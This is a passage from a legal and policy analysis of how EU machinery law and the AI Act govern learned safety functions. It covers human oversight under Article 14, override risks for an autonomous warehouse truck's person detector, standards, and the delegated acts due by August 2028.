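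CEMA's narrower reading fits the wording better, since "self-evolving" is a strange description of a system that cannot change, but the broader reading better fits the rule's purpose. A frozen detector can miss a crouching worker for the same reasons as one that keeps learning, and its manufacturer has just as much difficulty proving that it won't. Freezing prevents the detector from getting worse after the test, but it doesn't help with problems the test failed to detect.

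Until the Court of Justice decides between the narrow and broad readings, a manufacturer of frozen detectors has good reason to use a notified body. The manufacturer will have paid for an unnecessary examination if the narrow reading prevails. But if it assesses the detector itself and the broad reading prevails, its trucks will have gone through the wrong procedure, and authorities can restrict their sale.

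### Industry's request for a delay

In September 2025, four associations representing makers of construction equipment, machine tools, garden equipment and materials handling equipment asked the Commission to postpone the assessments under points 5 and 6. Their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025) proposed delaying them until at least 24 months after the Commission's guide had settled what the two points cover. They argued that functional safety is built into a machine's basic architecture, so a manufacturer needs to know which rules apply before it chooses a design. They also feared that authorities and notified bodies in different countries would interpret the points differently, distorting the market and producing unequal levels of safety. An ongoing Commission consultation on high-risk AI added to the uncertainty.

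The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed any delay. It argued that learned safety functions are in Part A because they are high-risk, and that workers need an independent check on them. The guide can explain the Regulation but not add to it, and ETUC considered Annex I clear enough already. Notified bodies also do not have to wait for harmonised standards. Accreditation can rest on a review of their procedures against the state of the art, the competence of their staff, demonstrations on test models, and information from manufacturers that use AI.

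ETUC's most convincing objection was to the open-ended date. The guide's chapter on AI was still unfinished in November 2026, so a 24-month delay would have lasted until at least November 2028. ETUC's claim that Annex I is clear is much weaker, because the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group reported disagreement among the guide's experts.

The associations later dropped the AI request without giving a reason and kept only the cybersecurity request, according to IBF Solutions' *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI regulations*. The Commission did not agree to that request, and in April 2026 it foresaw no delay. Points 5 and 6 will therefore apply with the rest of the Regulation on 20 January 2027, before anyone has settled whether they cover frozen models.

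### Standards for learned safety functions

The Commission adopted M/605, its request for standards under the Machinery Regulation, on 20 January 2025. The request includes AI-based safety features, and the machinery standards for these features are to build on general standards written for the AI Act. The most urgent standards were due by 20 January 2026, and the request remains valid until 2034.

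In April 2025, the European standards organisations' representative for machinery knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, possibly because few machines use AI for safety. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes from a year later, lists AI safety among the gaps that may lead the Commission to cite older standards with restrictions. Those standards would then give no presumption of conformity for a learned detector.

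A court case had meanwhile disrupted the citation of all kinds of standards. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones requested. This raised a copyright problem, because standards organisations finance much of their work by selling standards, and international bodies hold rights in many of the European ones. The European organisations stopped offering machinery standards for citation that month. They resumed in October 2024 with purely European standards, but those shared with ISO and IEC remained a problem. Shared standards make up 49% of the roughly 800 harmonised machinery standards, and most of the type-A and type-B standards on which the others rely. Citations had picked up by March 2026, when 21 were published and about 67 more were expected soon.

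Citation alone would not fill the technical gap. According to DGUV Test, none of the main functional safety standards (ISO 13849, IEC 62061 and IEC 61508) sets specific requirements for AI. Beckers considers their methods only partly transferable to AI. The methods help engineers estimate how often parts fail and check software against a specification, but nobody can write a complete specification of what a person looks like to a camera.

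Two technical reports offer some guidance, though neither gives a presumption of conformity. IBF Solutions describes ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) as a first attempt to bring the limits of machine learning into machinery safety. The draft of the new EN ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment, takes up its contents and addresses unintended changes in an AI system's behaviour. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes risk factors and methods for using AI within a safety function. It also covers using conventional safety functions to protect people from AI-controlled equipment. This second approach has a practical advantage for the truck maker because learned software can choose the route while a conventional laser scanner, which existing standards cover, stops the truck.

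## Human override in the EU AI Act

A laser scanner or an emergency stop can halt the warehouse truck, but neither corrects the faulty decision. If the route software has selected a flooded ramp, the truck will drive towards it again after a restart. If the person detector has misclassified a plastic sheet as a worker, the emergency stop does not help because the truck has already stopped, perhaps in front of a fire exit.

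The AI Act requires that people have authority over what certain AI systems decide, as well as over whether they run. Many of the systems it covers don't move anything. When software matches a face in a crowd to a name on a list, the harm comes from what people do with the match, so someone has to be able to reject it. With an autonomous truck, a person who can correct a bad route early may never need the stop button. A supervisor who can only stop and restart the truck is also hard to hold responsible for its decisions.

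### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of the text, gives the current wording. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It is especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, much as an emergency stop is for hazards that other safeguards have missed.

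The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both. For the truck, a built-in measure could be a screen that shows what the detector has registered, with a button for cancelling a route. The provider could also specify that the warehouse company must have a trained supervisor on shift whenever trucks and pickers share an aisle. According to *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrotechnical association VDE, deployers must appoint people with the competence, training and authority for the job. They must also suspend use of the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

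Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do:

1. Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies. The truck's supervisor should know, for example, if the detector often misses people who are kneeling.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. A supervisor who has read "aisle clear" a thousand times may stop looking at the picture.
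3. Interpret the output correctly. If the detector reports a person with a score of 0.4, the supervisor needs to know whether that means a 40% chance, and at what score the truck brakes.
4. Decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

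The fourth ability is to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Article 14 does not define these verbs, but on the truck they could mean ignoring a suggested route, replacing it with another, and calling the truck back after it has set off. Reversal suits decisions whose effects take time, but it is of little use for a decision not to brake, which may injure someone within a second.

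The fifth ability resembles an emergency stop, but it halts the AI system, which may be only one part of a machine. Because the system must halt in a "safe state", a stop button can't simply switch off the person detector and leave the truck driving without it. The machinery rules on failed protective devices also prohibit this. The provider therefore has to work out what the whole truck does when its detector halts.

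All five abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", which a provider can use to justify limiting one of them, or perhaps leaving it out. The qualifier does not apply to the basic duty in paragraph 1, so a provider would still break the law if it left out so much that nobody could oversee the system effectively.

### How Article 14 compares with machinery law

The table sets Article 14 beside the Machinery Regulation's rules on emergency stops and remote supervision.

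| | Article 14 | Emergency stop | Remote supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | People assigned to oversight | Anyone who can reach the device | The person responsible for supervision |
| On what | A decision of the AI system, or its operation | The hazardous process | The machine's movement |
| How fast | Not specified | As quickly as possible without creating additional risks | Not specified |
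| Resulting state | After a stop, a halt in a safe state; after an override, not specified | Stopped until someone releases the device | Stopped, restarted, or in a safe position and safe state |
| How the maker shows compliance | Technical documentation and instructions; the European standard is a draft | Technical file, usually based on established standards | Technical file; few detailed standards so far |

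Article 14 mainly adds the power to override a single decision. A supervisor could send the truck around the flooded ramp while it keeps working, whereas the supervisory function in machinery law allows no such order. Article 14 also adds a provision on automation bias. The nearest rule in the European Union's consolidated Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". That rule addresses fatigue, but a well-rested supervisor may still trust the detector too much.

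Article 14 is much weaker as a rule about stopping. It does not require a stop command to latch or set a response time. Nor does it specify how reliable the stop or the override must be, whereas ISO 13849-1 sets performance levels for emergency stops. An override that uses the same software and radio link as the faulty decision might satisfy Article 14, although the fault that makes the override necessary could also disable it.

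The gaps are understandable because Article 14 has to cover systems as different as face recognition and forklifts. For face recognition and other remote biometric identification, it generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, which would make no sense for braking. Article 14 also protects people only through those assigned to oversight. A warehouse picker who sees an autonomous truck coming can press an emergency stop button without anyone's permission, but Article 14 does not entitle the picker to override the truck's route.

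### When an AI system counts as high-risk

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an annotated edition of the Act, says in *Article 14* that Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. It will not apply directly to machinery, because the AI Omnibus leaves that to the delegated act due by the later date. The truck's classification still matters, since the delegated act is to carry over the requirements for high-risk systems.

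Under Article 6(1), AI in a product is high-risk only if it meets two conditions:

- The AI system is intended as a safety component of a product covered by listed EU product laws, or is itself such a product.
- The product must undergo third-party conformity assessment.

The AI Omnibus amended the definition of a safety component. Under the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property. It fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, automation, convenience or similar purposes does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

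The legislators wanted a narrower category because, according to a recital, the old definition was unclear and risked classing too many systems as high-risk. The recital adds that an AI system does not fulfil a safety function merely because it is part of a regulated product, and that the provider determines the system's intended purpose.

The truck's person detector easily meets the definition because its purpose is to prevent collisions. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, which Ahmadi and Haas (2026) of the law firm Taylor Wessing date to 19 May 2026, support this reading. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, they give AI-based collision detection in machinery as an example of a safety component, and software that forecasts crop yields as an example of AI that is not one. The guidelines create no obligations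 of their own, and the Commission published them two months before the legislators adopted the amended definition.

The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft, only the AI Act's definition of a safety component matters for this classification. The choice affects any detector that a truck maker develops and installs in its own trucks, because the Machinery Regulation's definition covers only components placed on the market separately, while the AI Act's has no such limit.

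The second condition is harder to apply. A truck with a built-in detector that keeps learning probably meets it, because the Machinery Regulation lists the machine as the product to be assessed, "in respect only of those systems". A strict reader could still object that the notified body examines only the detector, so the truck itself undergoes no third-party assessment. Under the AI Omnibus, an outside assessment required solely for other risks, such as radio interference, does not count, so the truck's radio link cannot make its detector high-risk.

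Whether the AI Act requires human oversight for a detector frozen before sale depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is unsettled. If CEMA's narrow reading is right, a frozen detector built into the truck needs no notified body. It would then be a safety component but not high-risk, so the Act would not require human oversight. The requirement might still apply to the same detector sold separately, because it would fall under Part B of the Machinery Regulation's list and its maker may lack the standards needed for self-assessment.

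### The unions' objection

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) fears that the definition will become too narrow. Writing in Social Europe after the AI Omnibus entered into force, it describes a forklift driver whose truck uses AI to detect imminent collisions and apply the emergency brake. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system does not recognise the colleague, and the driver brakes just in time. There is no record of whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. ETUC warns that any further narrowing could put such braking systems outside the high-risk category and remove the safeguards meant for them.

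The definition as adopted should still include the forklift's brake, because preventing a collision is the system's purpose and the exclusion for user assistance covers only aspects unrelated to safety. Since the recital leaves the intended purpose to the provider, a manufacturer might try to avoid the definition by describing the system as a convenience for the driver. The rule on dangerous failures should then still cover the system. The manufacturer could reply that the failure of an assistance system endangers nobody, because the driver still has a brake. That reply is weak if drivers have come to rely on the system, but it shows why the rule on dangerous failures is the part of the definition unions have most reason to defend.

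For now, manufacturers are more likely to avoid the high-risk category because their product does not require third-party assessment than because it falls outside the definition of a safety component. If the forklift's detector is built in and no longer learns, it may fall outside the category however broadly legislators define a safety component.

### When the override is the dangerous act

Under Article 6(1), the truck's route planner is not high-risk if it only saves time, so Article 14's requirements do not apply to it, even though people can usually correct its decisions safely. The requirements do apply to a detector that keeps learning, which is awkward because a person who reverses its decision to brake may cause an accident.

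Suppose the truck is travelling at 2 metres per second when it detects a worker 3 metres ahead. With the braking figures used earlier, it stops after 1.9 metres. But if a supervisor mistakes the alert for another false alarm and cancels the braking half a second after braking begins, the truck has already covered 1.4 metres and continues at its reduced speed of 1.25 metres per second. One second later, the supervisor sees the worker and presses stop. The truck covers the remaining 0.3 metres before its brakes act, and it hits a worker it would have missed if nobody had intervened.

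Waiting until the truck has stopped makes the decision easier but does not remove the danger. Suppose that 2 of every 100 automatic stops are for real people, and that a supervisor looking at the camera image recognises 95% of them. The supervisor then wrongly releases the truck once in 1,000 stops, or once every five days in a warehouse with 200 stops a day. Many of those people will step aside, but the wrong releases are still a regular hazard.

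An unrestricted power to override conflicts with the rule that the truck must perform its safety functions by itself, and with other rules in the Machinery Regulation. Protective devices must not be easy to bypass. Reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation must not lead to hazardous situations, and mistaking a person for a false alarm is a highly foreseeable error.

Article 14 can accommodate these rules, because it requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An override that makes injuries more likely would also defeat the purpose of oversight in paragraph 2, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider can therefore always let a person stop or slow the truck when the detector reports a clear aisle, since a mistake usually causes only a delay. Nobody should be able to cancel the braking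 remotely when the detector reports a person.

Someone still has to move a truck that has stopped for a plastic sheet. Machinery law allows a machine to run with a protective device disabled if the selected mode meets four conditions:

- It disables all other control modes.
- Hazardous functions work only while someone keeps operating a control.
- They work only in reduced-risk conditions.
- Nobody can set them off by acting on the machine's sensors.

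A technician could walk to the truck, look behind the sheet, select this mode and hold down a button while the truck creeps past at 0.3 metres per second. If the technician let go, the truck would stop within about 12 centimetres. The technician would be overriding the detector's decision, but only after checking the floor in person and while able to stop the truck almost at once.

Proportionality is a good answer to the danger of overriding a brake, but it leaves much to the provider's judgement. A provider could argue that providing no override is proportionate for a fast safety function, and Article 14 sets no clear threshold for an authority to reject that argument. The words "in any particular situation" support the opposite reading, and a provider that took them literally could build the remote cancel button from the example.

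### The European standard on human oversight

A harmonised standard could settle many of these details. In February 2026, VDE still expected a single standard, EN 18229-1, to cover logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, the standards committee had split the work into three parts, with human oversight in prEN 18229-3. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg, lists that part as still under development, although EN 18286, the AI Act standard on quality management, is already published.

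DIN, the German standards body, released the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes several matters that Article 14 omits or leaves vague. The draft has clauses on the reaction timeframe, on overload and conflict, and on testing for automation bias. It deals separately with disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and with the transition to a safe state. Another clause limits the residual risk that a provider may leave to the deployer's measures.

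The clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible may be the most useful for the truck. The draft also distinguishes continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and retrospective review. Emergency braking would fit retrospective review, since the truck brakes by itself and someone later examines the unnecessary stops and has the detector corrected. A supervisor could deal with a flooded ramp after an alert.

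BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice of the same draft, describes the standard as not specific to any sector, so a truck maker will still need machinery standards for the brakes, the stop circuit and the restart.

To publish AI standards sooner, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards organisations, adopted a temporary measure that lets a draft skip the formal vote if the public enquiry is positive. They then leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If they use this route for the oversight standard, manufacturers will get it earlier, but the first edition may contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), offers a guideline with practical recommendations on human oversight for use until the harmonised standards are approved.

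## How delegated acts carry AI requirements into machinery law and other sectors

Article 14 will apply to the warehouse truck only in the form the European Commission writes into machinery law. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products on one list, such as lifts, and hardly at all to high-risk AI in products on another, such as aircraft. Machines moved from the first list to the second on 27 July 2026.

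Article 14's wide scope makes it vague, which is a good argument for this change. A rule written only for machines could set a response time for a supervisor's stop command, require that command to work independently of the faulty software, and forbid cancelling emergency braking from a screen. But no such rule exists until the Commission drafts it, and the Commission may leave something out.

### From Section A to Section B

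Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. Section A includes the laws on lifts, toys, radio equipment and medical devices. High-risk AI in these products must meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those of the product law. Section B includes the laws on aircraft, road vehicles, tractors, trains and marine equipment. The AI Act leaves the requirements for AI in these products to each sector's own rules.

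The AI Omnibus deleted machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) give two reasons: the laws might overlap, and makers of AI-enabled machines needed a simpler framework. Only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines:

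| Provision | Purpose | Effect on the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6(1) | Classifies AI in products as high-risk | Decides whether the future AI requirements cover the detector |
| Article 60a | Lets member states allow tests in real conditions | The manufacturer may be able to try out a new detector in a working warehouse |
| Articles 102 to 110 | Amend other EU laws | None |
| Articles 111 and 112 | Cover older AI systems and reviews of the Act | Little or none |
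| Articles 57 to 59 | Set up sandboxes, in which authorities supervise the development of new AI | None until machinery law contains the AI requirements |

A member state that allows real-world tests under Article 60a must notify the Commission of its rules and require a test plan agreed with the authority. Article 60a includes most of the conditions in the AI Act's general article on real-world testing, such as oversight by qualified people, but omits the condition that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions. The omission makes some sense for a truck, since nobody can reverse a collision, but the detector is also least proven during testing.

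The move also exempts the truck's detector from the AI Act's fines, which IBF Solutions puts at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover for most breaches. Each member state sets its own penalties under machinery law, so they vary.

The AI Act requires companies to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use. Read literally, this duty no longer covers the truck's high-risk detector, which can fail to detect workers, but still covers a route planner that only saves time, because the restriction applies only to high-risk systems. The legislators are unlikely to have intended this.

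### What the Commission must add

New text in Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation obliges the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III. The additions must reflect the relevant requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which includes Article 14, and in Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73:

| AI Act | Subject | What it could mean for the truck's detector |
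|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management | The manufacturer reassesses the risks throughout the detector's life |
| Article 10 | Data | The training images include people who kneel or wear reflective vests |
| Articles 11 and 13 | Documentation and instructions | The warehouse learns in which conditions the detector misses people |
| Articles 12 and 19 | Automatic logs | The manufacturer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
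| Article 14 | Human oversight | Somebody can monitor the detector and step in |
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The detector works consistently and resists tampering |
| Article 17 | Quality management | The manufacturer has written procedures for design, testing and changes |
| Article 72 | Monitoring after sale | The manufacturer collects data on how the detector performs in warehouses |
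| Article 73 | Serious incidents | The manufacturer reports a serious injury within 15 days, or a death within 10 |

Logging is an example of the overlap that worried legislators. The Machinery Regulation already requires a self-evolving safety system to record how it reaches decisions and to keep the data for a year. If the AI Act had also applied directly, manufacturers would have had to define two sets of records and follow two retention periods. The Commission can now write one rule, though it would have to keep the longer retention period to avoid weakening machinery law.

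Other items will be harder to fit into Annex III, which covers the design and construction of machines. For example, the mandate names Article 73, on accident reporting. The Commission could require a truck to store the data an accident report needs, but the manufacturer must send the report. The Commission will therefore have to put an organisational duty into an annex that was not written for one.

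The mandate gives the Commission some freedom, because requirements can "reflect" Article 14 without copying it. But the Commission also has to take the AI Act's objectives into account and ensure a consistent level of protection, which would make it difficult to drop human oversight altogether. The Commission could still adapt oversight, for example by letting a supervisor stop the truck at any time but allowing only a technician beside it to release the brakes.

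The new requirements will apply only to the high-risk category. If a detector that stops learning before sale does not count as self-evolving, a truck with one built in may fall outside the requirements, however well the Commission drafts them. The Commission could also narrow the category indirectly by moving learned safety functions to the part of the Machinery Regulation's product list that can allow self-assessment.

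At the machinery expert group's April 2026 meeting, stakeholders asked whether a study of accident data might lead to changes in that list, and wanted the European Commission to consider removing products as well as adding them. The Commission replied that any amendment would go through the standard consultation.

### How the delegated act becomes law

The procedure for these delegated acts is as follows:

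1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council receive the documents at the same time. The Commission normally also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. The Commission adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council.
3. Either of them can object within two months, and either can extend this period by another two. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council a qualified majority.
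4. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

Parliament and the Council cannot amend a delegated act. If they consider the oversight requirements too weak, they must either accept them or block the whole act, which would leave machinery law without any of the additions until the Commission adopted a new one. Close to the deadline, a veto would be hard to justify to people who want more protection.

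The acts must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission would have to notify an act by 2 April 2028 to allow the full four months of scrutiny. A manufacturer that waited for the final text would then have as little as four months to change a truck whose safety functions are part of its basic architecture. An act adopted in 2027 would be much more useful because it would leave more time for such changes.

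As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft or opened a public consultation. In August, the trade union confederation ETUC wrote in Social Europe that a Commission proposal was already under way, but that nobody knew precisely what the requirements would look like. On 11 November, IBF Solutions still described the delegated acts and a related request for standards as "envisaged".

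Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. A machine that follows them is presumed to conform with Annex III "as regards high-risk AI systems". This presumption has almost no effect at present because Annex III does not yet contain requirements specific to high-risk AI. According to IBF Solutions, the EU's Official Journal cited the first AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 14 October 2026. The standard will help manufacturers meet the equivalent of Article 17 once the delegated act applies, but it will not help with human oversight.

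### The missing duty to appoint someone

Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to appoint competent people to oversee it. The article does not apply directly to AI in machines, and the Commission does not have to reflect it in Annex III. From August 2028, the truck's manufacturer will therefore have to build a detector that people can oversee, but neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation will require the warehouse to have anyone oversee it.

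The omission fits a law about products and their makers. The EU covers much of what that law omits in two directives on employers' duties, the 1989 Framework Directive on health and safety at work (89/391/EEC) and the 2009 Work Equipment Directive (2009/104/EC).

| Duty of the user under Article 26 | Nearest rule in the workplace directives |
|---|---|
| Assign oversight to competent, trained people with authority and support | Train the workers who use the equipment; if it poses a specific risk, let only those assigned to the task use it |
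| Follow the instructions for use | Choose suitable equipment and give workers adequate information about it |
| Monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a risk, and inform the provider | Assess risks and adapt the safety measures; no express duty to inform the manufacturer |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | None |
| Inform workers and their representatives before using the system | Consult them on the safety consequences of introducing new technology |

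Workplace law is stronger than Article 26 in some respects. It applies whether or not the AI is high-risk, so it covers a frozen detector and a route planner. It also requires employers to consult workers, whereas Article 26 only requires employers to inform them. The Work Equipment Directive addresses the warehouse's main hazard. Employers must organise work to keep people on foot away from self-propelled equipment or, if the work requires them to be there, take measures to prevent the equipment from injuring them.

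Its main weakness is that neither directive expressly gives anyone authority over an AI system's decisions. A warehouse operator could train a supervisor to use every control and then forbid them to stop a truck during the evening rush. The employer's general duty to protect workers is a good argument against such an order, but Article 26 would settle the matter more directly. The directives also protect workers, not shop customers, and they place duties on employers, so a farmer who works alone with a field robot may have no duties under them.

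The manufacturer can fill part of the gap through the instructions, if the delegated act keeps Article 14's option of specifying oversight measures for the user. If the truck's instructions called for a trained supervisor on every shift, an employer that ignored them would have trouble showing that it had met its general duty. But no provision expressly requires the employer to appoint this supervisor, even if the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on one. The Commission could address this by limiting how much of the risk a manufacturer may leave to the employer.

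Article 26 could still apply to AI in the truck. IBF Solutions points out that a system in a machine can also be high-risk because of what it is used for. If the warehouse used the truck's cameras to evaluate how fast each picker works, the system would fall under the AI Act's list of sensitive uses in employment. From 2 December 2027, the warehouse would have to appoint someone to oversee the scoring of pickers, but no equivalent rule covers the truck's collision-avoidance system.

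### The same truck on three sale dates

Suppose the manufacturer places three identical trucks on the market, each with a built-in detector that keeps learning. The rules depend on the date:

| | December 2026 | March 2027 | September 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery law | 2006 Directive | Machinery Regulation | Machinery Regulation with AI requirements, if the delegated act is on time |
| Who assesses the detector | Normally the manufacturer | A notified body | A notified body |
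| Emergency stop for functions other than travel | Required | Required | Required |
| Remote supervision | No specific rule | Required where relevant | Required where relevant |
| Limits on learning | No specific rule | Required | Required |
| Human oversight of the detector's decisions | No specific rule | Only the disputed duty to allow correction | Required, in a form still to be decided |

The largest change for this truck comes in January 2027, not August 2028. The March truck is the first that must have defined limits on its learning and the first whose detector an outside body must examine.

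The European Commission told the expert group in April 2026 that type-examination certificates issued under the Directive, such as one for a person detector sold separately, remain valid until they expire. A certified product must still meet the new requirements, but a notified body can issue a supplementary certificate that covers only AI safety, cybersecurity or both.

The September 2028 truck raises a problem that the move to Section B may have created. Under the AI Act's grace period for existing designs, a manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the high-risk rules start can keep selling new units without meeting those rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A lift model from 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without meeting the AI Act's requirements.

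That grace period covers obligations under the AI Act, but the truck's AI requirements will be part of the Machinery Regulation. That regulation applies to each truck when the manufacturer places it on the market, so a truck sold in September 2028 would have to meet the requirements even if the manufacturer had sold the same model since March 2027. The Commission could try to add a similar grace period to the delegated act, arguing for consistency with the AI Act, but the mandate requires the acts to apply by 2 August 2028, which leaves little room for an exception. Manufacturers may have given up a valuable grace period in return for a single law, and workers would be better protected on this point than under Section A.

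### The case for a single law

Manufacturers wanted one set of rules and one assessment. EUROGIP explains that the change should spare them two successive conformity assessments, one of the AI component under the AI Act and another of the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. In a July 2026 paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly, Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy reports that industry received the AI Omnibus well.

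The German government's role in the change is harder to document. The website humanxai (2026) relays a Politico report that Chancellor Friedrich Merz pushed hard for changes to keep Siemens and Bosch competitive. This account is second-hand, but it is consistent with the result.

The fear of two assessments was at least partly exaggerated. Under the AI Act, manufacturers of Section A products must follow the assessment procedure in the product law and include the AI requirements in it. They may also combine the two laws' risk management and quality systems. ETUC argues on this basis that the Act could already prevent duplication, and it is right that the Act did not require two separate procedures.

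A stronger practical argument for the change is that notified bodies for machinery no longer need an additional designation under the AI Act. Bodies that assess Section A products still do, and those already working under a product law must apply for it by 28 January 2028. Learned safety functions require outside assessment from January 2027, so a shortage of designated bodies could have kept trucks off the market. Machinery bodies will still need to find staff who understand machine learning, which is harder than completing the designation procedure.

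Manufacturers still have to consult both laws. They must use the AI Act's definition of a safety component and its Article 6(1) to determine whether the new part of Annex III applies, and the Machinery Regulation's different definition for everything else.

### Whether the change leaves a gap

ETUC describes the period until August 2028 as a "two-year limbo", in which machinery makers face no equivalent rules for AI safety functions. The dates support only part of this claim:

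| Situation | Start of the AI requirements for machines |
|---|---|
| Original AI Act | 2 August 2027 |
| AI Omnibus, if machinery had stayed in Section A | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Omnibus as adopted | By 2 August 2028, through the delegated act |

Moving machinery out of Section A of Annex I did not remove any protection that workers already had, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements had never applied to machines. The AI Omnibus delayed those requirements by a year for every product in Annex I, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready. The truck would therefore have been without them for just as long if machinery had stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on learned safety functions will apply for most of that period.

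ETUC's concern is much stronger for the period after August 2028, because machinery's move from Section A to Section B means the requirements no longer take effect by default. Section A requirements start on a fixed date unless legislators postpone them again, while machinery must now wait for the Commission to write its requirements and for Parliament and the Council not to object. If the delegated act is late, machines would be left without rules that already apply to lifts.

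The Commission has missed such deadlines before. EU law required it to adopt delegated acts by 13 December 2013 with criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals in biocides. It did not, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled in case T-521/14 that the Commission had broken the law. The court could not write the criteria itself, and they followed only in September 2017, almost four years late. That subject was unusually contentious, but the Commission has also missed a deadline under the AI Act. Its guidelines on classifying high-risk systems were due by 2 February 2026, and it published only a draft in May.

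The unions also fear that the Commission will dilute the requirements. ETUC wants a timetable with milestones, a role for trade unions and safety experts, and an account of how each safeguard carries over. The account would be the most useful, because a table matching each paragraph of Article 14 to a paragraph of Annex III would show Parliament, while it could still object, whether the power to override had been left out. ETUC also warns that standards cannot make up for an omission, since they explain how to meet a legal requirement but do not create one.

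The Commission might dilute Article 14's requirements, or it might copy them into Annex III almost unchanged. A near copy would satisfy the demand for equivalence but leave the truck maker with a vague power of override alongside the rule that the truck must perform its safety functions by itself. A precise requirement that departs from Article 14's wording could be safer for people in the aisle than a near copy.

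### Aircraft, vehicles, trains and ships

Machinery has a stricter mandate than the other sectors in Section B. For aircraft, road vehicles, tractors, trains and marine equipment, the AI Act requires only that the Commission take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain rules on AI safety components:

| | Machinery | Other Section B products | Lifts and other Section A products |
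|---|---|---|---|
| How the AI requirements arrive | Delegated acts add them to Annex III | The Commission considers them when it writes sector rules | The AI Act applies directly |
| Strength of the duty | Must "reflect" them and keep protection consistent | "Taken into account" | Full application, with possible limits |
| AI Act provisions covered | Chapter III, Section 2, and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 | Chapter III, Section 2 | All those for high-risk AI |
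| Deadline | 2 August 2028 | None | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 on users | Not included | Not included | Applies |

A duty to take a requirement into account allows the Commission to depart from that requirement for a good reason, such as an existing aviation rule that deals with the same risk. The duty arises only if the Commission writes a rule on a particular use of AI. For example, a driverless tractor falls under vehicle approval law, so the Commission need only consider human oversight for its AI. But a weeding robot in the same field falls under machinery law, so the Commission must write an oversight requirement if the robot's AI is high-risk.

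The argument for the looser wording is that these sectors already have authorities that understand the hazards and approve designs before use. An aircraft in flight, for example, can't stop the way a truck can, so an AI requirement that assumed a stop button would be useless there. Pilots already have procedures for disconnecting an autopilot and flying manually.

Aviation has gone furthest in turning the AI Act into sector rules. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on AI trustworthiness (NPA 2025-07), which ran until February 2026. The proposal sets out detailed specifications, and ways of complying with them, for the assurance of systems that learn from data, how people work with them, and ethics. It requires developers to define the conditions in which a system may operate and show that the training data represent those conditions. EASA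 planned a second proposal to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

EASA sorts AI systems by how they divide tasks and authority between the person and the system:

- **Level 1** systems assist a person. For example, software might mark the runway in a camera image while the pilot decides whether to land.
- **Level 2** systems work as part of a team with a person. They can take some decisions and carry them out, while the person monitors them and can step in.
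- **Level 3** systems decide and act with much less human involvement.

The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. The warehouse truck, which drives and brakes by itself and only occasionally calls on a supervisor, is closest to Level 3. The most developed proposal for applying the AI Act's requirements in another sector therefore covers less autonomy than machinery law already permits. The Commission can borrow EASA's method of defining operating conditions and testing data against them, but the proposal contains little on how one person should oversee a truck that works alone.

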